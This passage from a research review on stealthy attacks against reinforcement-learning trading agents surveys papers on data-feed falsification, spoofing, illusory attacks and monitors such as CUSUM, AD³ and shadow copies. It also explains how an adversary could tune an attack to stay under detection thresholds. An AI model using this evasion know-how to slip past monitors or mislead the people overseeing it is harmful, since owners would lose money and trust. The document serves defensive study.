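Removing nine tenths of the noise is hard. If the owner adjusts the agent's returns for a market index, the index must have a correlation of 0.995 with them. An index with a correlation of 0.9 would remove only 56% of the noise, and the 0.05% drag would still take about 470 days to find. The closest comparison is with what the same policy would have earned on true data, but the owner can't make that comparison when the adversary works through real orders, because they leave no true copy of the data.

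The owner can also look at turnover rather than returns. At a commission of 0.25%, a drag of 0.05% a day corresponds to extra turnover of 0.2. If the agent's daily turnover normally has a standard deviation of 0.05, that is an increase of four standard deviations on the first day.

### Ordinary reasons for losing money

The detection times are calculated for an agent whose normal results are known and stable. In practice, markets change, many trading agents get worse without any attack, and good strategies go through long periods of poor results.

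If the market changes and daily volatility doubles, detecting a given drag on returns takes four times as long. The normal average return may also shift, in which case a test for changes in the agent's results will flag the market's effect as an attack.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning approaches to Online Portfolio Management* (2023) clearly shows decay without an attack. Velay, Doan and colleagues trained 320 portfolio agents on stocks from the S&P 500, five copies each of 64 combinations of learning algorithm, input data and reward, and then tested them on 20 of those stocks in 2021 and 2022. The agents appeared to do well. The best ten combinations gained 23% to 28% over the two years, while a conventional benchmark portfolio lost 2%.

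Velay and colleagues compare the agents with a benchmark using the information ratio, which is the average return above the benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess. In the test, the ratio was only about 0.6 times its value on the validation data. Some of that drop was to be expected, because they had kept the version of each agent that did best on the validation data, and part of its success there would have been luck.

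Performance kept falling during the test, which selection can't explain. Among the best ten combinations, the information ratio averaged 0.04 to 0.05 and declined by roughly 0.004 to 0.007 a month. An attack that lowers returns by 0.05% a day, against daily noise of 1%, reduces the average return by 0.05 standard deviations. Ten months of natural decay at 0.005 a month would have the same effect. Velay and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned which stocks had done well in the past rather than patterns that would continue to hold, and some agents never changed their positions.

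An owner who sees this kind of decline can therefore plausibly attribute it to ordinary decay. The obvious remedy is to retrain the agent on recent data, but that could make the problem worse if the adversary has falsified those data. The agent's returns alone can't distinguish decay from an attack, but a good comparison with the same policy running on true data can, because decay would affect both.

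Bad luck can explain the losses from a slow attack as convincingly as the attack itself can. If an agent earns 0.05% a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, it has a 21% chance of losing money over a year. An attack that wipes out this average gain raises that chance to 50%, so a losing year is only 2.3 times as likely with the attack as without it. An owner who thought the odds of an attack were 1 in 1,000 should raise them to about 1 in 430 after a losing year, which would hardly justify shutting the agent down.

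Professional funds can underperform for years. Morningstar Magazine (2018) examined 5,500 fund histories over 15 years, and 3,790 of the funds beat their benchmarks before fees. Even among these successful funds, the stretches of underperformance it classed as incomplete averaged 133 months, just over 11 years.

### Small is not the same as stealthy

Russo and Proutiere argue that limiting the size of a perturbation does not guarantee stealth, because a size limit ignores both the detection method and how the system normally changes from one step to the next. A false price can be close to the true one and still form part of a sequence that the market would almost never produce.

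Russo and Proutiere propose limiting the evidence an attack leaves per step, the $I$ in the formula above, instead of the size of each change. They tested the idea on an agent managing an inventory of goods under uncertain demand, using attacks that alter the agent's actions after it has chosen them. For a trading agent, the equivalent would be changing its orders on their way to the exchange. An attack designed to leave little evidence did about as much damage as one with a size limit, but took roughly three times as long to detect. They also found that random attacks are generally harder to detect than ones that follow a fixed rule.

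Researchers have since been slow to adopt this view. Li and colleagues treated an attack as stealthy if it altered few steps. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) measured the largest change to any input and also checked whether a detector flagged the victims' actions as abnormal. In 2026, He and colleagues gave two detectors 1,000 altered states from each attack. This tests whether individual states look suspicious, but their attack coordinates its perturbations over time.

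Checks on single observations can miss a slow attack. If an adversary lowers every one-minute return in a feed by 0.02 standard deviations, no single return looks odd, but the average is two standard errors below where it should be after 10,000 minutes and four after 40,000. Wu and colleagues note that the damage an attack does to a reinforcement learning agent may also take many steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to evaluate.

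### Stealth over a whole sequence

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define detectability over everything the victim experiences. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of complete sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution when the adversary follows policy $\nu$. An $\epsilon$-illusory attack solves

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

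Here $\epsilon$ limits the evidence in the sequence, not the size of a perturbation. The limit applies to any detector that uses these sequences, because the KL divergence bounds how low a test's false alarm and missed attack rates can both be. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack perfect if the divergence is zero, in which case no test on the sequences can do better than guessing, however long it runs.

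Their smallest example has two possible situations, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An ordinary attack always reports the wrong one, which reduces the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0 but also swaps how often the two reports appear. The perfect attack always lies in the rarer situation and lies half the time in the more common one. The victim then sees each report exactly as often as it would without an attack, yet its expected reward still falls to 1/6, which is five-sixths of the damage the ordinary attack does.

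A similar attack is conceivable in a market. A stock might rise or fall by 1% each day, with a 55% chance of repeating the previous day's direction. A trend-following agent that buys after a rise would earn 0.1% on an average day of holding it. If an adversary reversed every movement in the agent's price feed, the false series would have exactly the same statistics as the true one, so no analysis of the feed alone could expose the attack. But the agent would buy after real falls and lose 0.1% on an average day of holding. Detecting this change of 0.2 percentage points from returns would take about 155 days of holding, while comparing the feed with a second one would reveal the attack on the first day.

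Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their learned "illusory" attacks on four standard control problems, including balancing a pole and making simulated robots run. They gave the victim a detector trained on clean sequences and set it to raise false alarms 3% of the time. It caught earlier attacks almost every time but caught the illusory attacks very rarely. The earlier attacks did more damage than the illusory ones when there was no detector, but almost none once the researchers counted every detected attack as a failure.

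Ten people also watched videos of the two simpler problems. They easily recognised the earlier attacks but found the illusory ones only slightly more suspicious than clean runs. Ten is too small a sample to show that people can't tell the difference, and the participants saw only short sequences.

The adversary in these experiments knew exactly how each environment responds to the victim's actions. Nobody has an equally exact model of a market, so a perfect attack on a price feed would be much harder to construct. *CIVA*, a later paper, uses a weaker version of the illusory attack for comparison. This version penalises only the distance between each altered image and a prediction of the clean one, so it no longer limits the evidence of an attack across the whole sequence.

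### What the defender can see

A defender with no outside data for comparison can still check whether the agent's new data are consistent with its earlier data. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies this check in a simplified learning problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and learns their average rewards. The adversary lowers the rewards the algorithm sees for most arms so that it settles on the arm the adversary prefers.

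Their defence is a homogeneity test, which asks whether all the rewards from an arm could have come from the same distribution. After $n$ rewards from an arm, the test draws a band of half-width

$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3\delta}}$$

around the average so far, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards, $N$ the number of arms and $\delta$ the permitted probability of a false alarm. If no single value lies inside all the bands drawn for an arm, the test declares an attack.

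With 10 arms, noise of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 5%, the confidence band around an arm's average reward has a half-width of 0.36 after one reward and 0.056 after 100. Suppose an arm's first reward is 1.0 and the adversary lowers every later one to 0.5. The first band runs from 0.64 to 1.36, and the band after 100 rewards runs from about 0.45 to 0.56. They don't overlap, so the test raises an alarm. If the adversary instead subtracts 0.5 from the first reward onwards, both bands centre on 0.5, so they overlap and the test raises no alarm.

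Wang and colleagues found that the test exposes most earlier attacks because they lower rewards too aggressively. They then asked which attacks remain possible if the test may detect them with a probability of at most $\delta$. Against two popular algorithms, UCB1 and ε-greedy, the answer depends partly on chance. If the first arm's first reward exceeds the true average of the adversary's preferred arm by more than $\beta(1)$, a stealthy attack will very probably fail. If the gap is smaller, they give an attack that usually succeeds. It lowers the rewards of most of the other arms by constant amounts, as in the example. In simulations of 10,000 and 20,000 rounds, the test soon detected an earlier attack but never detected the new one.

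The bandit model assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but market returns do not. A homogeneity test on a trading agent would have to tolerate changes in the market, and the more change it tolerated, the more an adversary could do undetected. The lesson about constant reductions applies more easily to trading. If an attack was already under way when the owner began keeping records, comparing the agent with its past shows no change.

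*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for detection in another case, where the adversary secretly replaces the victim's actions. The defender watches the sequence of states but learns the average reward only at the end. Over unlimited time, a fixed pattern of replacements is certain to be detected if it changes how often one state follows another. Otherwise it is never detected, however much reward the victim loses.

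Under this condition, if a trading agent is too small to move the market, an adversary could replace all its orders without leaving a trace in the price data. But the agent's holdings would be wrong immediately, and anyone who checked them would notice.

Detection can also depend on whether the agent or the attacker understands the environment better. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) considers an attacker who first watches a system, then takes control of it and feeds the agent a simulation of normal operation. After each step, the agent compares the long-term reward it expected with the reward it received plus the estimated value of the new state. Without an attack, the average difference is at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the error in the agent's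 estimates.

If the adversary's simulation is imperfect, its mistakes shift the averages by at least some amount $\Phi_{\min}$. The detector can guarantee to catch the attack without false alarms only if

$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\epsilon.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the adversary's mistakes have to be about four times as large as the agent's own error. Rani and Franceschetti show that detection still works if the adversary attacks only from time to time, so the adversary can't reliably avoid detection by pausing the attack.

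The guarantee needs a long record in which the same situations keep recurring, but markets rarely repeat themselves exactly. Trading agents also tend to estimate future reward poorly because so much of it is noise. A trading agent has no obvious advantage over an adversary in understanding the market, since the adversary can study the same price history. Its owner's advantage has to come from information the adversary can't alter, such as an independent price feed or the broker's record of the account.

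## What monitoring could catch a slow attack?

The owner of a trading agent could catch most tampering with a data feed by running a second copy of the agent on data from another source and comparing the two copies' decisions. Attacks through real orders are harder to catch because every source reports the same order book. For those, the owner has to look for fake orders or signs of manipulation in the agent's own trades and returns. The researchers whose detectors appear below worked with order books, video games, simulated robots, product recommendations and fund managers. None of them tested their detectors against a long-horizon attack on a trading agent.

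### Checking the data

The owner compares two price feeds by matching their records on the exchange's timestamps and subtracting one price from the other. Two honest feeds from the same exchange should agree to the cent on the last trade, so even a small falsification stands out. Nehemya and colleagues' perturbation moved a $141 stock by about four cents. False alarms would come mainly from delays, later corrections, and adjustments for dividends and stock splits.

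The comparison is less exact for cryptocurrencies, whose prices differ between exchanges. Suppose the difference between two feeds, measured each minute, has a standard deviation of 0.05% without manipulation, and an adversary lowers one feed by 0.02%. That shift is too small to stand out in any single minute, but the average of 100 independent differences has a standard error of 0.005%, so the shift is four standard errors. In practice, detection would take longer than 100 minutes, because price gaps between exchanges often last more than a minute and successive differences are therefore not independent.

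An adversary who knows about the averaging could raise half the prices and lower the other half. The average difference would stay at zero, but the variance of the differences would rise by 16%. Detecting that rise with the same confidence takes about 1,250 independent differences, so the adversary would delay detection but not prevent it.

An adversary inside the agent's own data processing can give the policy false numbers even though the raw feeds agree. A separate program should therefore rebuild the processed input from the second feed, so the owner can compare it with what the policy received.

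A monitor can also check whether the volumes in an order book match the new orders, cancellations and trades, since nothing else can change them. If 300 units stand at a price, 100 trade, someone cancels 50 and no new orders arrive, 150 should remain. An input that shows 1,150 contains 1,000 units that nobody ordered. This check would expose fake volumes that an adversary wrote into the feed, but not the same volumes placed as real orders.

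Without a second source, the owner can still check whether the data look normal. Wu and colleagues describe a detector for robot path planning that learns the main patterns in normal data, then measures how badly new data fit them. A similar detector for a portfolio might flag a bank stock that moves differently from all the other banks. But real company news has the same effect, and a change of 0.02% is far too small for the detector to notice at a single step.

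### Looking for fake orders

Exchanges are best placed to look for spoofing. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) describes surveillance systems such as Nasdaq's SMARTS as reasonably accurate because they have the full order book, which most researchers can't obtain or afford.

A simple rule would flag any large order that its sender cancels soon after a trade on the other side of the book, but honest traders cancel orders too. Market makers, for example, often quote at several prices to limit their losses if the price jumps. An outsider also usually can't tell whether the cancelled order and the trade came from the same account.

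In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) used machine learning instead of a fixed rule. Confirmed cases of spoofing are scarce, so they inserted artificial ones into the order books of Cisco, Tesla and Intel from 2 January 2015. One neural network condensed the five best price levels on each side, and another combined the result with hand-designed indicators. They trained the second network partly on labelled examples, so that its outputs for normal and manipulated sequences would be far apart. A standard anomaly detector then flagged suspicious sequences.

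| Method | Share of manipulation caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector alone | 74% | 16% |
| With a network trained only to reproduce its input | 73% | 24% |
| With the order-book network and labelled examples | 95% | 40% |

Even the best version raised about 1.5 false alarms for each correct one. If real spoofing were ten times rarer than in the test data, the same detector would raise about 15 false alarms for each correct one. Lin and Yang weighted catching manipulation much more heavily than avoiding false alarms, so a stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more manipulation.

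They also found manipulation harder to detect when they spread it over several price levels, so a spoofer could avoid some alarms by splitting up its orders. They trained their detector on artificial cases, and its error rates could be higher against spoofers who behave differently.

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, avoided the need for labelled cases by asking whether each order would be useful to a spoofer. They trained a network to predict how the price would move in the second after a new order, given the order's size, its distance from the best price and recent trading. They then imagined a trader with $100 of cryptocurrency to sell and calculated

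$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost without the large bid}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost with the large bid}].$$

The cost includes the risk that the large bid fills and the trader has to sell what it bought. If $\Delta C$ is positive, the bid would be profitable as a spoof. The calculation takes less than 100 microseconds per order, which is fast enough for live monitoring.

Fabre and Challet applied this test to 88 million orders placed on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, between 4 and 7 December 2024. It flagged about 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, or roughly 2.7 million in four days, far more than anyone could investigate. An order that could work as a spoof may have been placed in good faith. The data included no trader identities or confirmed cases, so they could not calculate an error rate.

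Almost none of the flagged orders stood at the best price, where they would be most likely to fill. A monitor that tracks only the balance between the best bid and the best ask would miss most of them. But the test assumes that a spoofer wants to profit from its own sale. An adversary who only wants to harm a particular agent might accept a loss and place orders too risky for the test to flag as spoofs.

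Researchers have begun to study how manipulators adapt to monitoring. *TradeGauntlet* (2026) cites work in which a trading agent discovered spoofing by itself while a second program learned to recognise and discourage it. It also compares compliance controls by testing them against adversaries that search for better ways to split their orders over time. This is more useful than testing on a fixed set of artificial cases, because a real spoofer would also change its methods after being caught.

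### Watching what the agent does

Turnover is probably the most useful number to watch because needless trading caused most of the damage in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Turnover also rises in volatile markets even without an attack, so the owner should compare each day's turnover with that of past days of similar volatility.

An adversary who knows about this check has to cause less trading to avoid detection. In the earlier example, normal daily turnover had a standard deviation of 0.05. At a commission of 0.25%, extra turnover of that size costs only 0.0125% a day, or about 3% a year. To cause larger losses with the same turnover, the adversary would have to forecast which assets are about to do badly.

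The pattern of trades can matter as much as the amount. An adversary who repeatedly pushes an agent out of an asset and lets it return creates a regular oscillation in the portfolio. Wu and colleagues describe a detector for groups of cooperating agents that looks for brief anomalies, lasting changes and regular oscillations. The same approach could detect this attack, unless the adversary varied the timing.

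A more general method is the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³), from *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021). When nobody is attacking, it first records how often the agent follows each action with each other action. During use, it calculates the KL divergence between these frequencies and the current ones, and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold by a set percentage during a time window. On the video game Freeway, it detected every attack without false alarms in 12 of 15 set-ups.

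Suppose that an agent which has just bought a stock normally holds it at the next step 90% of the time and sells it 10% of the time. Under attack, it holds 80% of the time and sells 20%. The divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044.$$

Random variation also produces divergence, averaging about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ purchases. After 100 purchases this is 0.005, so the attack stands out clearly, but after ten it is 0.05, slightly more than the attack produces.

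This explains why, as Wu and colleagues note, AD³ can raise many false alarms in short tasks. They add that it is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks, and its designers intended it for perturbations that continue throughout an episode. An adversary who attacks only at a few well-chosen moments is therefore hard for it to detect. A portfolio agent also chooses from a continuous range of allocations, so the owner would have to sort its actions into groups, such as "buy", "hold" and "sell", before using AD³.

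Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems*, trained a classifier to detect one type of attack from the complete action sequences of agents that recommend products. They found that it could also detect several other types, and attribute this to different attacks causing similar actions. A slow attack on a portfolio might not resemble those attacks, because its designer would be trying to keep the agent's behaviour normal.

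Some attacks leave the statistics of the agent's actions unchanged. In the earlier example of a price feed with every movement reversed, the trend-following agent buys and sells in the same patterns as before, but at the wrong times. AD³ monitors only the actions, so it would not detect this attack.

The owner can also test how sensitive each decision is by running the policy on several copies of the input, each with tiny random changes. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to alter a decision tends to leave the input close to the point where the decision switches, so the copies would produce very different decisions. However, the same happens without an attack when the agent rates two assets almost equally. An adversary could also avoid detection by using more of its perturbation budget to push the input well past the switching point. This check is plausible for trading agents,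 but its error rate on them is unknown.

### Adding up small losses

An attack on a trading agent can be easy to see in the agent's results if the owner knows what its normal results are. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati compared the targeted agents' rewards over 50 simulated days with and without an attack, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The distance was 0.72 for the baseline agent, 0.64 for the ensemble and 0.54 for the industrial agent.

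A distance of 0.54 means that an alarm set at some cut-off would go off on attacked days 54 percentage points more often than on clean days. With gaps this large, roughly 7 to 13 days of each kind would be enough to show a significant difference at the 5% level.

These figures are favourable to the defender because the attack was severe, the researchers knew which days it affected, and the clean days came from the same simulated market. A real owner has only past results for comparison, and a change in the market alone could produce a similar distance. Ataiefard and Hemmati did not use the test as a detector and left training anomaly detectors to future work.

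For a loss that builds up slowly, a better tool is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. It keeps a running total of unexplained losses and works as follows:

1. Calculate the day's shortfall $x_t$, which is how far the agent's return fell below a comparison, such as a second copy of the agent.
2. Subtract a reference value $k$, equal to half the daily drag that the test should catch.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
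4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $h$.

As a formula,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

Suppose the shortfall has a standard deviation of 0.10% and the owner wants to catch a drag of 0.10% a day. The reference value is then 0.05%, and the owner sets the threshold at 0.40%. The attack starts on day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
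| Shortfall (%) | 0.03 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Running total (%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.33 | **0.44** |

The test raises an alarm on day 11, the seventh day of the attack. No single day's shortfall reaches two standard deviations, so a rule applied to each day separately would probably have missed the attack.

The reference value is half the drag because a shortfall of that size is equally likely with or without the attack. Larger shortfalls are evidence for an attack, and smaller ones are evidence against it. The reset stops a long run of good days from hiding a later attack.

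The threshold determines how often the test raises a false alarm. If the noise is normal and independent from day to day, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Daily drag | Days until an alarm | Wealth lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 338 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 179 | 1.8% |
| 0.02% | 100 | 2.0% |
| 0.03% | 60 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 27 | 1.3% |
| 0.10% | 8 | 0.8% |

An adversary who knows the settings would therefore do best with a drag of about 0.02% a day. This would take only 2% of the agent's wealth in the average time before an alarm. The test also goes off about once every 338 days without any attack, and an owner who had already investigated several false alarms might dismiss the next one and reset the test. Keeping the settings secret would make the best drag harder to choose. Wang and colleagues, in their study of bandit algorithms, assumed that the attacker knew the defender's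 false-alarm setting.

CUSUM works equally well on turnover. Extra turnover of one standard deviation a day would raise an alarm after about eight days and would have cost the agent only 0.1% of its wealth by then.

The test can't make up for a poor comparison, though. If the owner applies it to raw returns with daily noise of 1% and accepts the same rate of false alarms, it takes about 130 days to detect a daily drag of 0.10%. By then the agent has lost 12% of its wealth.

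Fund investors already use this method, and the earlier figure of 40 months for judging a fund manager comes from it. In the abstract published by IBM Research, Philips, Yashchin and Stein say that no other procedure detects underperformance as quickly at the same rate of false alarms, and that the method works for almost any distribution of returns.

A Morgan Stanley investment group's own version, described in *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025), also compares each manager with similar managers. The group notes that no independent party has tested it. Comparing a trading agent with similar agents would remove some of the market's noise too, but it would hide an attack on a data feed they all use.

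### When normal results are uneven

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) shows that CUSUM can do badly on reinforcement learning agents. The usual version assumes results are independent and equally noisy, but an agent's rewards often depend on one another and vary more at some times than at others.

Their test first uses clean runs to learn how the rewards at different steps vary together, which they record in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It then calculates a weighted sum of the new rewards $X$,

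$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X,$$

and raises an alarm if the sum is too low. If the steps are independent, this simply gives less weight to noisier ones.

Suppose an agent's returns are three times as noisy in the morning as in the afternoon, and an attack lowers both by the same amount. The test then gives the morning a ninth of the afternoon's weight and needs only 36% as many days as a test based on the plain average.

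An adversary could exploit these weights by attacking only in the morning. For the same total loss, the weighted sum would then fall by only a fifth as much, and the plain average would be the better test. Greenberg and Mannor saw a similar failure when they lengthened the pole in a balancing task. Rewards fell at some steps but rose slightly at the most heavily weighted ones. Running several tests in parallel, including one on the plain average, gave reasonable results in every case they tried.

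Running several tests repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. To control this, Greenberg and Mannor drew complete clean runs at random, joined them into artificial histories and applied all the tests to each one. They set the threshold so that only 5% of these histories would raise an alarm. The actual rate was close to 5% per 30 to 50 episodes. If one episode is a trading day, 5% per 50 episodes means about one false alarm every four years.

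In three simulated control tasks, the method detected an increased penalty on the agent's movements every time, usually within a few episodes, while CUSUM and the plain average rarely detected it. For a simulated running robot, a 30% increase was detectable over a short period, but a 10% increase required a longer one. The owner of a trading agent should therefore check for losses over both short and long periods.

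Trading data would be harder to work with. Greenberg and Mannor recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 clean episodes per task, although 300 gave reasonable results for the running robot. At one episode per trading day, 300 episodes take more than a year and 10,000 take about 40 years. The method also assumes that episodes are independent, but volatile market days tend to cluster. Most importantly, the owner has to be sure that nobody was attacking the agent while recording the clean episodes.

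### Running a second copy

A shadow run does not require a clean history. The owner runs a second copy of the policy on independently sourced data, without placing orders, and compares its portfolio weights with the live agent's. Both copies face the same market at the same time, so ordinary decay affects both.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) uses a similar comparison for image-based agents, without a second data source. The method predicts the next video frame from earlier ones, then compares the policy's choice for the predicted frame with its choice for the frame it receives. A large difference suggests an attack. This works less well in markets, where the next price movement is mostly unpredictable and news alone may cause a large difference. A slow attack would also corrupt the earlier data used for the prediction.

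A second feed can make the comparison very precise, because a fixed, deterministic policy must produce identical weights from identical inputs. Small differences between the feeds that are unrelated to an attack will still cause some disagreement. If they lead the two copies to invest 5% of their wealth differently, in assets whose daily returns differ by a standard deviation of 2%, the gap between the copies' daily returns has a standard deviation of 0.1%, which is the noise level in the CUSUM example above.

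Many policies take the previous portfolio weights as an input, so the owner has to decide which weights to give the shadow agent. If it receives the live agent's weights, any disagreement between the two must come from the current data. If it keeps its own, the growing gap between the two portfolios shows how much the attack has cost in total. The owner can run both versions to get both measurements with little extra computing power.

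An adversary who knows about the shadow copy can try to keep the disagreement small, but this also limits the damage. Suppose the two copies' portfolios never differ by more than 1% of wealth. Even if the adversary moves that 1% into an asset that does 5% worse than the alternative that day, the agent loses only 0.05% of its wealth.

Commission is the exception for agents that trade often. Moving 1% of the portfolio into another asset costs 0.005%, but doing so in each of the 270 minutes of a Taiwanese trading day would cost about 1.3%. The owner should therefore compare the turnover of the two copies as well as their weights.

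The adversary could instead falsify both feeds, so the sources need to be independent. Two suppliers that buy their data from the same company offer little protection.

A shadow run also can't reveal an attack that affects both copies equally. If the adversary poisoned the training data, both copies use the same corrupted policy. The owner could train another agent on a trusted archive of data, but two separately trained agents will make different decisions for many reasons unrelated to an attack.

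Real orders also affect both copies, because each sees the same book. Ataiefard and Hemmati could measure their attack's effect by rerunning the market without the adversary, which is possible only in a simulation. An owner could at best approximate this by giving the shadow an order book that leaves out recent orders, such as those less than a minute old. If the shadow often disagrees with the live agent, short-lived orders are driving the agent's decisions, whether or not anyone intended them to deceive. An adversary could respond by leaving its fake orders in the book for longer, but they would then be more likely to fill.

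## Which defences make a trading agent harder to mislead?

A limit on how much the agent may trade is the most predictable protection, because it caps the cost of needless trading however the adversary misleads the agent. Training can also make a policy less sensitive to false data, but nobody appears to have tested a trained defence against a long-horizon attack on a portfolio agent. Researchers working with trading agents mostly changed the market or added random noise, while work on defending agents against falsified inputs used games, robots and simulated cars.

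| Defence | What researchers tested it on | Did an adversary falsify the inputs in the final test? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to prices in training | Portfolio agents | No |
| Training against an adversary that changes market conditions | Simulated market makers, agents trading funds | No |
| Smoothness penalties and certified bounds | Games and control tasks | Sometimes; certified bounds rest on calculation |
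| Several input filters combined | Simulated cars | Yes |
| Turnover caps and stop rules | No published test against these attacks | No |
| Hiding part of the order book | Simulated rule-based traders | Yes, through fake orders |

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training is a loop:

1. Hold the agent's policy fixed and train an adversary to lower its reward.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the data or market that the adversary produces.
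3. Repeat, because the improved agent will have different weaknesses.

With agent policy $\pi$ and adversary policy $\nu$, the aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

An agent trained against an adversary learns to resist only the attacks that adversary can carry out. Training against one that alters closing prices does not prepare the agent for fake order volumes. If training leaves out commission, the adversary gains nothing by causing needless trades, so the agent doesn't learn to resist attacks that cause them.

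*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning in Portfolio Management* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used "adversarial training" to mean adding random noise to the price data before each training episode. No attacker chose the noise. The paper gives the noise distribution as N(0, 0.002) without specifying whether 0.002 is the standard deviation or the variance. The typical error was therefore 0.2% of the closing price used to scale the data if it is the standard deviation, or 4.5% if it is the variance.

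Their agents traded five randomly chosen Chinese stocks at a 0.25% commission, using a network similar to EIIE. The table shows averages over the 25 pairs of results they list.

| | With noise in training | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily return | 0.34% | 0.29% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Maximum drawdown | 37% | 14% |

Liang and colleagues found all three differences statistically significant, so the noise raised returns but also made the worst losses much larger. The drawdowns are hard to trust, though, because nine of the 25 agents trained without noise have a maximum drawdown of exactly zero, which would mean that a portfolio of volatile stocks never lost value. The researchers also never attacked their agents, so it is unknown whether the noise would protect them against a planned attack.

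In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market-making agent against an adversary that also learned. The agent traded a single asset in a mathematical model of a market, for up to 200 steps per run. The adversary controlled the drift of the price, how often other traders' orders arrived, and how quickly the chance of a trade fell as the agent quoted further from the market price.

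When the adversary controlled only the drift, it learned to push the price down whenever the agent held shares and up whenever the agent had sold shares it did not own. This lowered the agent's expected gain, which at each step includes the term $bH$, where $b$ is the drift and $H$ is the agent's inventory. The agent's best response was to keep its inventory small.

The researchers then tested the agents 100,000 times in a standard market without an active adversary. The Sharpe ratio here is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation.

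| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation of wealth | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Random market conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
| Adversary controls order arrivals only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 |
| Adversary controls drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
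| Standard market, with a penalty for holding inventory | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |

Training against the full adversary reduced the agent's average wealth by about 3% but cut the variation in its wealth by almost half. Training under random conditions barely helped. Training against an adversary that controlled only order arrivals didn't help either, because the adversary prevented trades and the agent never learned about the risk of holding inventory.

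The last row weakens the case for training with an adversary, because a penalty for holding inventory gave nearly the same Sharpe ratio without one, though with lower wealth. A comparable remedy for a portfolio agent would be to train it with a higher commission than it will actually pay, so that it learns to trade less. Any test of adversarial training for portfolio agents should include this simpler remedy for comparison.

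These results also say little about false data. The market maker's inputs were the time and its own inventory, and both were always correct.

*Robust Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2023) extended this work by letting the market maker refuse to quote, or quote on only one side. Occasional refusals improved its returns, its Sharpe ratio or both. The agents rarely needed the option, and some quoted 99.9% of the time. This is encouraging for any defence that lets an agent stop trading at dangerous moments, but here too the adversary changed the market and not the agent's inputs.

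### A 2026 successor

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test on trading agents in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*. They trained a neural network to generate artificial market histories from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. An adversary then altered the indicators to produce markets in which the trading agent did badly. To keep the training stable, each side trained against an average of its opponent's past policies instead of only the latest one. The agent also estimated the hidden state of the market from what it observed.

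Each agent traded one exchange-traded fund, a fund whose shares trade like a stock, and decided once a day whether to bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. The researchers tested the agents on nine funds, using real data from 2021 to 2024. The comparison below averages the results over the nine funds.

| Training | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 9.7% | 25% |
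| Adversary alters the agent's observed state, no market generator | 8.9% | 21% |
| Market generator with random changes to the indicators | 12.0% | 23% |
| Market generator with an adversary choosing the changes | 16.5% | 18% |

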